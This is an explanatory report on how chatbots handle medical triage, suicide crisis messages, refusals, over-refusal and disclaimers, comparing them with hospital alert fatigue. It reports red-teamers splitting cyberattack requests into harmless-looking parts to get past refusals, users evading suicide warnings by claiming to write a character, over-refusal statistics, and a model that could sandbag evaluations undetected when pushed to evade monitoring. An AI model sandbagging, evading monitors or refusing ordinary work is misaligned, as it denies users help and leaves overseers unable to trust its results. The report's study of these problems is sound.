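In every missed emergency, the chatbot advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. When it gave overly urgent advice to patients who could have stayed at home, it usually told them to see a doctor within weeks and never told them to go to an emergency department. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) wrongly reported that the chatbot had told these patients to seek immediate care.

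The 52% figure comes from only two emergencies, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. The chatbot noted a sign that the patient was not breathing well enough, but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. When the researchers later tested the chatbot on four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, it gave the right advice all 128 times. Across both sets, it missed the emergency in 33 of 192 responses, or 17%.

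Neither percentage estimates how often the chatbot misses emergencies in real use, because the researchers chose which emergencies to include. The 64 emergency responses are also closer to four observations than to 64 because, as one of the journal's reviewers pointed out, the 16 variations mostly left the advice unchanged. In borderline cases, reassurance from friends or family made the advice change more often, in 13.3% of responses rather than 3.3%. But of the 40 changes in those cases, with or without reassurance, only 21 were towards less urgent care.

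### Why moving the threshold would not fix the advice

The chatbot's answers suggest that it did not reliably tell emergencies from minor illnesses. Lowering its threshold, so that it recommends urgent care for less worrying symptoms, would solve the problem of missed emergencies only if it rated emergencies as more serious than minor illnesses and the threshold was too high.

The table shows the chatbot's 16 answers for each of two cases, the asthma attack and a sore throat that needed no treatment, both in the version with symptoms only. It also shows what would happen if every answer moved up or down one level.

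| | Asthma attack (an emergency) | Sore throat (safe at home) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual advice | 1 emergency department, 15 within 24 to 48 hours | 13 within 24 to 48 hours, 3 at home |
| One level more urgent | 16 emergency department | 13 emergency department, 3 within weeks |
| One level less urgent | 1 within 24 to 48 hours, 15 within weeks | 13 within weeks, 3 at home |

Making every answer more urgent would catch every asthma attack but send most people with a sore throat to the emergency department. Less urgent answers would bring the sore throat advice closer to correct but leave most asthma patients waiting weeks. A finer adjustment could help only if the model had an internal rating that separated the two cases, which the study did not measure. The chatbot gave a confidence score with each answer, but within a given case, answers with higher scores were no more likely to be right.

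Adding test results and other findings cut over-triage of patients who could have stayed at home from 95% to 34%. Under-triage of emergencies was slightly higher with the findings than without them (56% against 47%), though this difference could easily be due to chance. People at home rarely have blood test results available, so the 95% figure is probably more relevant to them.

Over-triage may also weaken the chatbot's advice in a real emergency. In the alarm experiments, people responded less when fewer alarms were true. Someone who gets the same "24 to 48 hours" for a sore throat and for an asthma attack has little reason to treat the attack more seriously. This is an inference from other settings, because the chatbot study did not include real users.

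### An unpredictable crisis banner

One of the original scenarios involved a 27-year-old man with suicidal thoughts and a method in mind. The crisis banner, which links to a crisis line, appeared in all 16 responses when he gave only his symptoms. It appeared in none of the 16 when he added normal blood test results, although those results did not reduce the danger. All 32 responses advised him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the physicians considered acceptable.

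The researchers then added scenarios, for a total of seven. The table groups the results using the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Passive ideation means wishing to be dead without thinking of ending one's life, and active ideation means thinking of ending it.

| Type of suicidal thoughts | Banner shown, with test results | Banner shown, without test results |
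|---|---|---|
| Active, method in mind (3 scenarios) | 0 of 48 | 16 of 48 |
| Active, no method in mind (3 scenarios) | 16 of 48 | 7 of 48 |
| Passive (1 scenario) | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

Ramaswamy and colleagues call this pattern "paradoxically inverted" because the banner appeared more reliably for one patient with no method in mind than for most of those who had one. But across all seven scenarios the difference is small, with the banner appearing in 17% of responses to patients with a method in mind and 20% of responses to the others. In a published reply to the journal's reviewers, Ramaswamy (2026) wrote that "no systematic relationship emerged" between the banner and clinical severity, which describes these numbers better. The lack of a relationship is still a serious fault, since the people at greatest risk were no more likely to see the banner.

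Lowering the threshold could improve the banner more than the medical advice. OpenAI could show the banner after any mention of suicidal thoughts, which would cover all seven scenarios, and an unneeded banner burdens a user much less than an unneeded trip to hospital. But the banner would also appear for people who are writing a novel or worrying about a friend. The researchers tested no messages of that kind, so their results can't be used to estimate how many false alarms such a rule would produce. No threshold would make the banner appear more reliably for the people at highest risk unless the software ranks them higher.

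### OpenAI's reply and a retest

OpenAI said that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. According to eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?*, a spokesperson told CNBC that the company had designed the tool for conversations in which users can ask follow-up questions and add context. The tool also had limited availability while OpenAI worked on its safety. OpenAI said at launch that it was not intended for diagnosis or treatment (Healthcare Brew, 2026).

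The first objection has some merit. The study's prompt told the chatbot to use only the information provided and to choose a level even if it would normally ask a question. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much such rules matter. They gave the 60 original cases, in their basic variation, to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They kept the original wording or rewrote it as a patient might, and either required the model to answer with a single letter or let it reply freely. Two of the six models then converted all the free replies to the four levels.

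| Wording and type of answer | Acceptable advice, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free reply | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording, free reply | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's wording, letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Letting the models reply freely instead of choosing a lettered answer made little difference to overall accuracy but tripled the rate of missed emergencies. Scoring explains much of that increase. In free replies, the models often gave conditional advice, such as seeing a doctor that day and going to the emergency department if a blood sugar reading was high. The judges scored this as "within 24 to 48 hours", and so as a miss, although many clinicians would consider it sensible. Free replies had the opposite effect in the researchers' earlier experiment with a different asthma case, where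 one model chose the wrong letter all 25 times but recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could reply freely.

The physician who checked the ratings also doubted that the emergency department was the only defensible advice for the asthma patient in the original study. If the physician is right, most of the 33 misses are questionable.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health because it was not available in their region, so their results do not rule out problems with it. On the same 60 basic cases, ChatGPT Health gave acceptable advice 80.0% of the time, about the same as the newer models. The newer models also made both kinds of error, with judges recording 137 ratings of under-triage and 170 of over-triage in their free replies to patients' wording. Changing the threshold would therefore again reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

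Chatbots could perform better or worse in real conversations than in these tests. They can ask whether an inhaler has helped, but users may leave out important symptoms or misunderstand the advice. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes a randomized trial in which language models gave accurate advice on their own but much less accurate advice when members of the public supplied the information.

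Tests of later models suggest some progress, although they used different cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) tested models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 8, and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11. Crisis responses look weaker. *Large language models for late-life depression* (2026) rated the crisis response as complete in 12 of 30 cases for ChatGPT, 8 for Gemini and 4 for Doubao, a Chinese chatbot.

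### More than 100 referrals in the Raine case

All these tests measure whether the chatbot shows a message when it should. A lawsuit against OpenAI raises the question of what happens when someone receives such messages repeatedly. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued the company that August.

In its answer to the court that November, OpenAI said ChatGPT had directed Adam Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). Claims Journal (2025) and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) report the same figure. OpenAI called his death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT caused it. It said he told the chatbot he had had recurring suicidal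 thoughts for years before using it. It also said he got around the warnings, for instance by claiming to be "building a character" (described in Newser's *Parents Suing Over Teen's Suicide*).

His parents give a very different account in the *First Amended Complaint*, written by their lawyers at Edelson PC. They allege that ChatGPT became their son's closest confidant and drew him away from his family. They also allege that it urged him to keep his suicidal thoughts from them, gave him information about methods, and continued the conversation after he disclosed suicide attempts. Tech Policy Press reports that, according to the lawsuit, OpenAI's own software flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called OpenAI's response to the lawsuit "disturbing" and accused the company of blaming the boy for using the chatbot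 in the way it was programmed to work.

OpenAI's count does not by itself contradict the family's account. A chatbot could refer someone to a helpline 100 times and still give harmful replies in the same months. In that case, the referrals would differ from hospital alerts because the chatbot's other replies would undermine them.

We cannot tell from this case whether he habituated to the messages, meaning that he responded less because he had seen so many. Ray and colleagues' definition of alert fatigue requires a sustained fall from an earlier rate of appropriate responses, and a total of 100 referrals does not show his response rate at any point. The referrals may never have had any effect, or other replies may have undone their effect. He may also have followed some of them. According to OpenAI's filing, he told the chatbot that he had repeatedly reached out to people, including some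 he trusted. Even a full record of one person's conversations could not show how he would have responded to fewer messages.

The total also does not show how often ChatGPT should have referred him to help and did not. The transcripts might show this. OpenAI submitted them to the court under seal, but reported in December 2025 that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed (OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025)).

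### Refusing harmful help and refusing to engage

The family wants ChatGPT to end a conversation automatically when a user discusses methods of suicide or self-harm, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). Their complaint says that OpenAI's earlier rule was to refuse such requests outright, and that OpenAI replaced this rule in May 2024 with instructions to give users space to "feel heard and understood" and not to leave the conversation.

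These positions combine two decisions that a chatbot can make separately: whether to provide information that could help someone harm themselves, and whether to keep talking to a person in distress. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) argues that a chatbot should withhold the harmful information without abandoning the person. Someone who says they are thinking about suicide has usually not asked for anything harmful, and a flat refusal does not address their distress.

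Goel and colleagues gave eight language models 3,247 social media posts that expressed suicidal thoughts or concerned self-harm. Each model received the post by itself, with labels identifying its suicidal or self-harm content, with a response protocol developed with clinicians, or with both the labels and the protocol. A separate model judged whether each reply refused to engage and whether it had any of 29 faults, such as overlooking the person's distress or giving inaccurate information.

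Three of the models refused fairly often, including Phi-4-mini, which refused 21% to 28% of posts. The others almost never refused, but many of their replies were faulty. Labelling the posts reduced refusals but did not make the replies safer. On posts from a Reddit support forum, Llama-3.1-8B refused to engage with 12.9% of posts without labels and 1.2% with them, but the share of its replies with at least one fault rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. The labels led another model to give more irrelevant helplines and more unwarranted advice to seek urgent help.

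The protocol worked much better. It required the models to acknowledge what the person had said, ask about immediate safety and help them find support. When combined with the labels, it cut the share of faulty replies on the Reddit posts to between 1.9% and 3.3%, depending on the model.

To test whether this was simply because the models refused less, the researchers compared Phi-4-mini's internal activity when it processed ordinary harmful and harmless instructions, and used the difference to locate a pattern linked to refusal. They then removed that pattern while the model replied to a set of Reddit posts that included all those it had refused. Explicit refusals fell from 19.7% to 0.5%, but faulty replies rose from 44.7% to 71.4%. When they partly restored the pattern while the model was following the protocol, it refused more often, but only 3.7% of its replies were faulty. The protocol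 therefore improved the content of the model's replies as well as reducing refusals.

The results are less certain for real conversations because the models answered single posts and no one measured whether the replies helped anybody. Some of the protocol's instructions also matched the judge's criteria, which would make the improvement look larger. But the experiment gives good reason not to treat a low refusal rate as a sign of safety.

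The protocol also has three tiers: crisis, elevated and standard. In the crisis tier, the chatbot puts immediate safety first and gives crisis resources. In the standard tier, it responds with empathy and avoids an unnecessary crisis referral. Like the Boston drug alerts, this design reserves the strongest message for the greatest danger, which could stop users from seeing a helpline number every time they mention feeling low. But it depends on the model putting people in the right tier, and the ChatGPT Health results show that this kind of sorting can fail badly.

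### Bringing in another person

A crisis message leaves the next step to the user, who may be in no state to take it. OpenAI has begun to involve other people. It introduced parental controls in September 2025, and parents who use them can receive safety notifications about their teenager's use of ChatGPT. In February 2026, it announced a "trusted contact" feature that would let adults name someone to notify when they may need support (OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026)). The announcement does not specify how serious a conversation must be to trigger a notification or how often notifications are false alarms.

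Those numbers matter because acute danger is rare. Suppose software monitors a million teenagers for a week, 1,000 of whom are in acute danger. If it detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, parents will receive 900 justified notifications and 9,990 false ones, so only about 8% of the notifications will be right.

A human reviewer could check each case before anyone contacts a parent. If reviewers forwarded 90% of the true cases and 5% of the false ones, parents would receive 810 justified notifications and about 500 false ones, so 62% of notifications would be justified. But the number of teenagers in danger whose parents were not notified would rise from 100 to 190. All these rates are invented, but they show why a company should publish the real ones, including how many cases its reviewers wrongly dismiss. Review would also delay notifications in an emergency.

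A false alarm here does more harm than an unneeded banner because it reveals something about a private conversation. A teenager who expects that may stop confiding in the chatbot or switch to one that notifies nobody. For some teenagers, a parent is part of the problem. Parents who receive several false alarms may also take the next alert less seriously, which would shift alert fatigue from the user to the person who is supposed to help. Adults who name a trusted contact at least choose who will be alerted, but the most isolated people may have no one to name.

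## Refusals in general-purpose chatbots

Unlike a crisis message, which lets the user continue, a refusal withholds some or all of what the user asked for. A chatbot may refuse because its developer trained the language model to decline certain requests, or because a separate classifier blocks a request that the model might have answered.

### How a chatbot comes to refuse

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI used to train its models to refuse. The method treated each request as either safe or unsafe. During reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones, the model earned rewards for helping with safe requests and refusing unsafe ones.

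A model trained to refuse dangerous requests has to infer the user's intent from the wording, and harmless requests often share words with dangerous ones. For example, someone might ask "how to kill" a frozen computer program, but the same phrase appears in requests that the model has learned to refuse. If the model relies too heavily on the phrase, it will refuse both.

Researchers built several tests for this kind of over-refusal in the early 2020s. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) describes XSTest and OKTest as sets of safe prompts that look risky, and OR-Bench as a much larger set of the same kind. Anonto and colleagues rewrote such prompts from three earlier collections and found that Llama 2 13B, a Meta model from 2023, refused 62% of the rewritten versions, while OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini refused 3.8%. The set-up may have inflated these rates,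 because the researchers put each prompt inside a safety instruction and counted replies containing words such as "sorry" as refusals.

Classifiers add a second layer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released that September, describes the ones used for cybersecurity. A probe monitors the model's internal activity during every exchange and flags exchanges that seem related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines those exchanges, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block. When it blocks, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces.

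### Error rates in late 2026

Anthropic tests its models on harmful requests and on harmless requests about sensitive subjects, in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The table shows how often each model helped with a harmful request and how often it refused a harmless one. Anthropic tested the API, the connection that software developers use, without added instructions. Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, gives the model extra instructions about safety.

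| Model | Harmful answers, API | Harmful answers, Claude.ai | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

The extra instructions reduced harmful answers and increased over-refusal for all four models, much as a stricter alert threshold would. With them, Fable 5.1 gave about 90% fewer harmful answers but refused roughly one harmless request in 300. A model can also improve on both measures, as Fable 5.1 did on Claude.ai, where it gave fewer harmful answers and refused fewer harmless requests than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

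Some of the answers graded as harmful are debatable cases. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on the API came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case, Fable 5.1 declined to name a dose for injection but described how to make the injection safer. Anthropic says its strict grading flagged many replies of this kind even though they discouraged drug use.

These rates would produce far fewer false alarms than typical drug alerts. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 requests on sensitive subjects are harmful. At Fable 5.1's rates on Claude.ai, the chatbot would decline or safely redirect nearly all 100 and refuse about 34 of the harmless ones, so about 75% of its interventions would be correct. In the first worked example, which has the same base rate, 8.3% of the drug check's alerts were correct. If only 10 of the 10,000 requests were harmful, the share of the chatbot's interventions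 that were correct would fall to 23%.

However, Anthropic ran these tests without its classifiers, which can block many more harmless requests. When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic said it had tuned the model's safeguards conservatively so it could release the model quickly. The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests.

People in certain fields encountered refusals much more often. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. The model also refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Test questions are more technical than most people's, so these rates are not typical. But a biologist could have lost access to the strongest model for most technical questions while its over-refusal rate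 on Claude.ai was 0.59%.

In August, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers also block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch. They still block more than Opus 5's, which Anthropic accepted because Fable 5.1 is more capable at cyberattacks.

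OpenAI also reports progress on both kinds of error. A chart in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than earlier models and was more helpful with legitimate ones. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to add excessive or judgmental caveats. These can make an answer tiresome to read, but an over-refusal rate would not measure them.

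### Rewarding a safe answer

Chatbots that can only help fully or refuse handle dual-use questions badly. These questions have legitimate purposes, but a detailed enough answer could help someone cause harm. With GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI introduced safe-completion training, which focuses on whether the answer is safe and relies less on guessing the user's intent.

The training has two stages. First, the model learns from examples to consult a written safety policy and choose one of three responses. It can answer in full, give general guidance without operational detail, or decline with a reason and some safer alternatives. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, a scoring system gives each answer a helpfulness score and a safety score, both between 0 and 1, and multiplies them:

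Reward = helpfulness × safety

An answer can score high on helpfulness by doing what the user asked, or by clearly explaining a refusal and offering useful alternatives. An answer that seriously violates the policy gets a safety score of 0, so it earns nothing however helpful it is.

Yuan and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to ignite a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away and asks for the battery, wiring and electric current needed, along with the chance of a misfire. A technician planning a fireworks display or someone building a bomb might ask this. The table describes three real answers from OpenAI's models, but the scores are invented.

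| Response | What the user receives | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A one-sentence apology | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Partial answer | No figures, but relevant safety standards, advice to use manufacturers' data and certified equipment, and an offer to draft a checklist | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Full answer | A worked calculation and a list of parts | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

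The full answer to the original question came from o3, a model trained with the older method, and the partial answer came from GPT-5. When the researchers reworded the question to sound slightly more suspicious, without changing the information requested, o3 refused.

The partial answer would serve a professional fairly well, because manufacturers publish the missing figures. A bomb-maker could look for those figures too, so withholding them mainly adds work and delay.

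Multiplying the scores could still teach a model to accept a minor violation to give a more helpful answer. If the full answer had a safety score of 0.7, its reward would be 0.7, higher than the partial answer's 0.6.

Under the new policy, the model can give an overview of how car thieves operate, because a general answer would not make theft much easier. But if a user states a clear intention to cause harm, the model should still refuse to give information that the policy would otherwise allow.

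### Did the answers become safer?

In a controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking. This second comparison is more realistic but less conclusive, because those models differ in many other ways. Another language model graded the answers to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users.

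In the controlled experiment, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and had little effect on safety for clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. GPT-5 improved on o3 by 9 percentage points for dual-use prompts and 10 for malicious ones.

In the controlled experiment, helpfulness on malicious prompts also rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. The scale gives a bare refusal 1 point and a reply that offers only safety information 2 points, so much of the gain may come from adding explanations and advice to refusals.

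Human reviewers reached similar conclusions on 2,000 prompts concerning illegal behaviour. They did not see OpenAI's safety policy or know which model had written each answer.

| | Older training, controlled | Safe completion, controlled | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged more helpful than its rival | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The remaining errors also seem to be less serious. On 620 prompts related to dangerous biology, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. These percentages cover only unsafe answers, so a model could lower its figure by adding mildly unsafe answers. The human reviewers, however, rated every answer, and the share they considered clearly unsafe fell by a third in the controlled experiment and by half between o3 and GPT-5.

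On malicious prompts about illegal activity, the controlled version did slightly worse than the older training. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were mostly minor, as we would expect if the reward sometimes favours a small violation.

OpenAI was testing its own method, but the human ratings and controlled design make the main findings fairly convincing. The ratings are weaker evidence of whether partial answers meet users' needs, because the reviewers were not the people who asked the questions.

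### Similar requests, different answers

The two versions of the fireworks question show that a refusal can depend on wording alone. To study this across more prompts, Anonto and colleagues wrote five paraphrases of each of 2,000 prompts and kept those that passed automatic checks for meaning and harmlessness. They then compared each refused prompt with the five most similar accepted prompts and scored how differently the model processed them.

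Two small open models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B, each refused about 4.7% of the prompts. But 40.9% of Mistral's refusals counted as severely inconsistent with its acceptance of similar prompts, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. Anonto and colleagues conclude that models with similar over-refusal rates can differ greatly in consistency.

The two models differ less than these percentages suggest. The average inconsistency score was 0.737 for Mistral and 0.670 for Qwen, and this modest difference put many more of Mistral's refusals above the 0.75 cut-off for severe inconsistency. The check for similar meaning was also loose, so some paraphrases may have asked for something different. A simpler measure would be the share of requests that a model accepts in one wording and refuses in another.

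A model can also change its position during a single conversation. In child safety tests on the API, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.9% of single harmful requests but behaved appropriately throughout only 84% of longer conversations. Claude.ai's instructions raised the second figure to 100%. In other areas, Anthropic's reviewers noticed the model sometimes relaxing a limit it had set earlier. It was also slightly more willing than its predecessor to speak as a violent extremist when the user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise.

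Inconsistent refusals give people a reason to argue. If rewording a request often works, both honest and malicious users learn to try again.

### After a refusal

Refusals can be especially hard on people who want emotional support, including those who disclose suicidal thoughts. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 21 mental health professionals and 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support, then interviewed ten of the professionals and six of the users. Thirteen of the 32 users had experienced a refusal while seeking support.

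The survey asked participants to rate examples of refusals from extremely harmful (1) to extremely helpful (7). Professionals gave an average of 4.07 and users 3.64, both close to the neutral midpoint of 4. Ratings varied widely within each group, so the difference between the averages is weak evidence that the groups disagree. Participants rated the refusals as more harmful in the first few hours (3.49) than over the following days or months (4.07).

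The examples came from news reports and Reddit, where people are more likely to describe bad experiences than good ones. Average ratings near neutral are therefore somewhat better than we might expect. But participants were judging other people's conversations, which is different from receiving a refusal while in distress.

Tang and colleagues argue that the effect of a refusal depends on what comes before and after it. A user who expects the chatbot to act as a therapist may feel more let down than one who knew its limits from the start. They recommend explaining those limits early, wording refusals supportively, suggesting help that suits the person, and continuing to support them afterwards.

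They also count a reply as a refusal if it redirects the conversation and fails to meet the user's reasonable expectations. Many safe completions would qualify, so a developer that switched to them could report fewer refusals while users felt turned away just as often.

Developers also need to know what people do after a refusal. A user may rephrase the request, give up, or switch to another chatbot, and the over-refusal rate is the same in each case. Interviews with six users can describe these reactions but can't show how common they are.

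Testers from Trajectory Labs, who were paid to get past refusals, spent about 74 hours trying to obtain working cyberattacks from Fable 5.1. The model blocked requests in which they stated this goal. In ten sessions, they split a task into smaller requests that each looked defensive or educational. They got no working attack in six of these sessions, and in the other four they succeeded only with help from a second, less capable model. The testers reworded their requests and switched tools, but they had far more skill and persistence than most users.

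Developers can make it harder for users to get around a refusal by rewording the request. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of a set of disguised requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers have much less control over what users can get from another company's model.

### How far a refusal resembles a hard stop

Like the warfarin block in Philadelphia, a refusal can keep someone from something they legitimately need. But a hospital clinician has to order drugs through the hospital's system, while a chatbot user can often turn to another chatbot or a search engine. The value of a refusal therefore depends on how hard it is to find the same help elsewhere.

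Suppose 1,000 people ask a question and 10 of them intend harm. Refusing everyone turns away 990 harmless users. If eight of the ten find the answer elsewhere, the refusal stops two, or one for every 495 harmless users it turns away. Refusing would be worthwhile if the answer could help start an epidemic, but not if it could help steal a bicycle.

The person at risk may also be someone other than the user. A drug alert is meant to persuade a clinician who presumably wants to protect the patient, so it fails if the clinician stops reading. A warning would give someone planning an attack no new reason to stop, because they already intend the harm. A refusal can work without the user's attention or agreement, so it is more suitable than a warning when the user may be the source of the danger.

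A legitimate user, by contrast, needs to know about a refusal in order to look for help elsewhere. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 sometimes switched to Opus 4.8 partway through a task. The switch appeared in a separate log, so someone who read only the response could have missed it. If a model quietly did poor work instead of refusing, users would find that even harder to notice. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected.

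### Exceptions for verified users

Developers can reduce the need for exceptions by choosing more carefully what to block. Fable 5.1 lets anyone search for security flaws in source code, the human-readable form of a program, which defenders usually have. It blocks the same search in compiled programs because attackers often lack the source code. Some people have innocent reasons to examine a compiled program, though, and they still need an exception.

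Anthropic offers one underlying model in two forms: Claude Fable for everyone, and Claude Mythos, which has looser safeguards, for vetted users. Security teams and life scientists can apply for Mythos access through verification programmes, which Anthropic had recently expanded when it published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). People without this access can still get an answer from a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most applications send flagged cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions to Opus 5.

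Verification avoids one weakness of the Philadelphia block, where clinicians often had to phone the pharmacy while a patient waited. A research team can get approval before it needs the model, then work without being interrupted at each request. Verification also makes sense statistically because, if vetted users are much less likely to intend harm, a larger share of the blocks they encounter will be false alarms.

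But the system works better for professionals than for people with an occasional need. A student or journalist with one technical question may not qualify or think it worth applying. Approval also shows who someone is but doesn't show what each request is for, so a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen password could misuse the access.

OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. This could spare everyone else some needless refusals. Anyone flagged by mistake would face more of them, and would need some way to learn about the flag and appeal it.

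## Standing disclaimers and scheduled reminders in chatbots

Some chatbot warnings depend little, or not at all, on what the user says. A line under the chat box may state that the chatbot can make mistakes, an answer about a rash may open with a note that the model is not a doctor, and a companion app may remind users every few hours that they are talking to a machine. These warnings take little work to add and, unlike refusals, don't block anything. But their repetition is a reason to expect users to ignore them, as clinicians ignored most repeated alerts.

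### The decline of "I am not a doctor"

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou measured how often language models add a medical disclaimer. They collected 500 questions that people commonly search for online, 100 each on symptoms and treatment, emergencies, medication safety, mental health, and test results. Between February and April 2025, they asked 17 models released from 2022 onwards each question three times. An answer counted as having a disclaimer if it said that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, but not if it only suggested seeing a doctor.

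| Year of the models' release | Models tested | Average share of answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

The average fell with each year of release, but it depends heavily on a few models and topics. The only model from 2022, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, added a disclaimer to 80.7% of its answers on mental health and to an average of 12.7% on the other four topics. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash added one to 57.2% of its answers. If the 2024 average of 7.5% is a simple average of the nine models, as the 2023 and 2025 figures are, the other eight averaged about 1.3%. That would mean most developers had nearly stopped using these disclaimers a year earlier than the table suggests.

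Sharma and colleagues also asked the models to interpret 1,500 medical images (mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin). They report that disclaimers fell from 19.6% of answers for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025 models. The second figure doesn't fit their detailed results, in which Gemini 2.0 Flash added a disclaimer to 68.8% of answers about chest X-rays and more than a quarter of answers about the other images. The four 2025 models average about 10%, so disclaimers on images seem to have halved.

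Across all years, disclaimers were most common in answers about symptoms (14.1%) and mental health (12.6%). They were less common in answers about test results (5.2%), emergencies (4.8%) and medication safety (2.5%). Yet a question about combining two drugs seems to need a disclaimer at least as much as a question about a cough. Sharma and colleagues suggest that companies may be more cautious about emotionally sensitive subjects and underestimate the risk of a wrong answer about drugs or tests.

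### Newer tests, with higher counts

Models that no longer describe their own limits may still tell people to see a doctor. In July 2025, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues tested four models on 227 real questions from patients who had not yet seen anyone about their symptoms. They report in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (2026) that 97% of the 908 answers advised consulting a professional. One of the models was xAI's Grok 3, which had included no disclaimers in its answers to Sharma and colleagues' questions. In this study, 89% of its answers told the patient to see a professional, urgently or otherwise.

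The advice was more urgent for more urgent cases, which is encouraging. But about a third of the patients had symptoms they could have treated at home or left for a while, and three of the four models told most of these patients to see a professional too. Nearly everyone got the same basic advice, so only its urgency could help a patient decide what to do.

Some recent tests have also found many disclaimers in the narrower sense. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, published in 2026, found health disclaimers in 82.8% of written answers about back pain, including every answer from ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. When the questions included images, the share fell to 28% overall and to zero for those two models. But *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* found disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about children's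 hip X-rays. Sharma and colleagues had found almost none when they asked late-2024 versions of the same model about chest X-rays.

The way people ask probably explains part of this. Someone who describes their own back pain is more obviously seeking medical advice than someone who types a short search query. Tests that query a model directly also miss any notice an app shows around the conversation. Sharma and colleagues measured a real decline for their questions, but it does not show that medical disclaimers have disappeared from chatbots.

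### Lost protection or less clutter?

Sharma and colleagues think the decline in disclaimers leaves patients less protected. A fluent answer can sound like a doctor's, and a patient who trusts it may delay treatment. They want every medical answer to include a disclaimer adapted to how serious the case is. They also found that models that interpreted images more accurately used fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64), and they worry that this will encourage people to trust a model that still makes mistakes.

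The same correlation could support the opposite view, because a more accurate model gives fewer answers that need a warning. Developers also have reason to treat needless caveats as a fault, as OpenAI did when it tested GPT-6 Astra.

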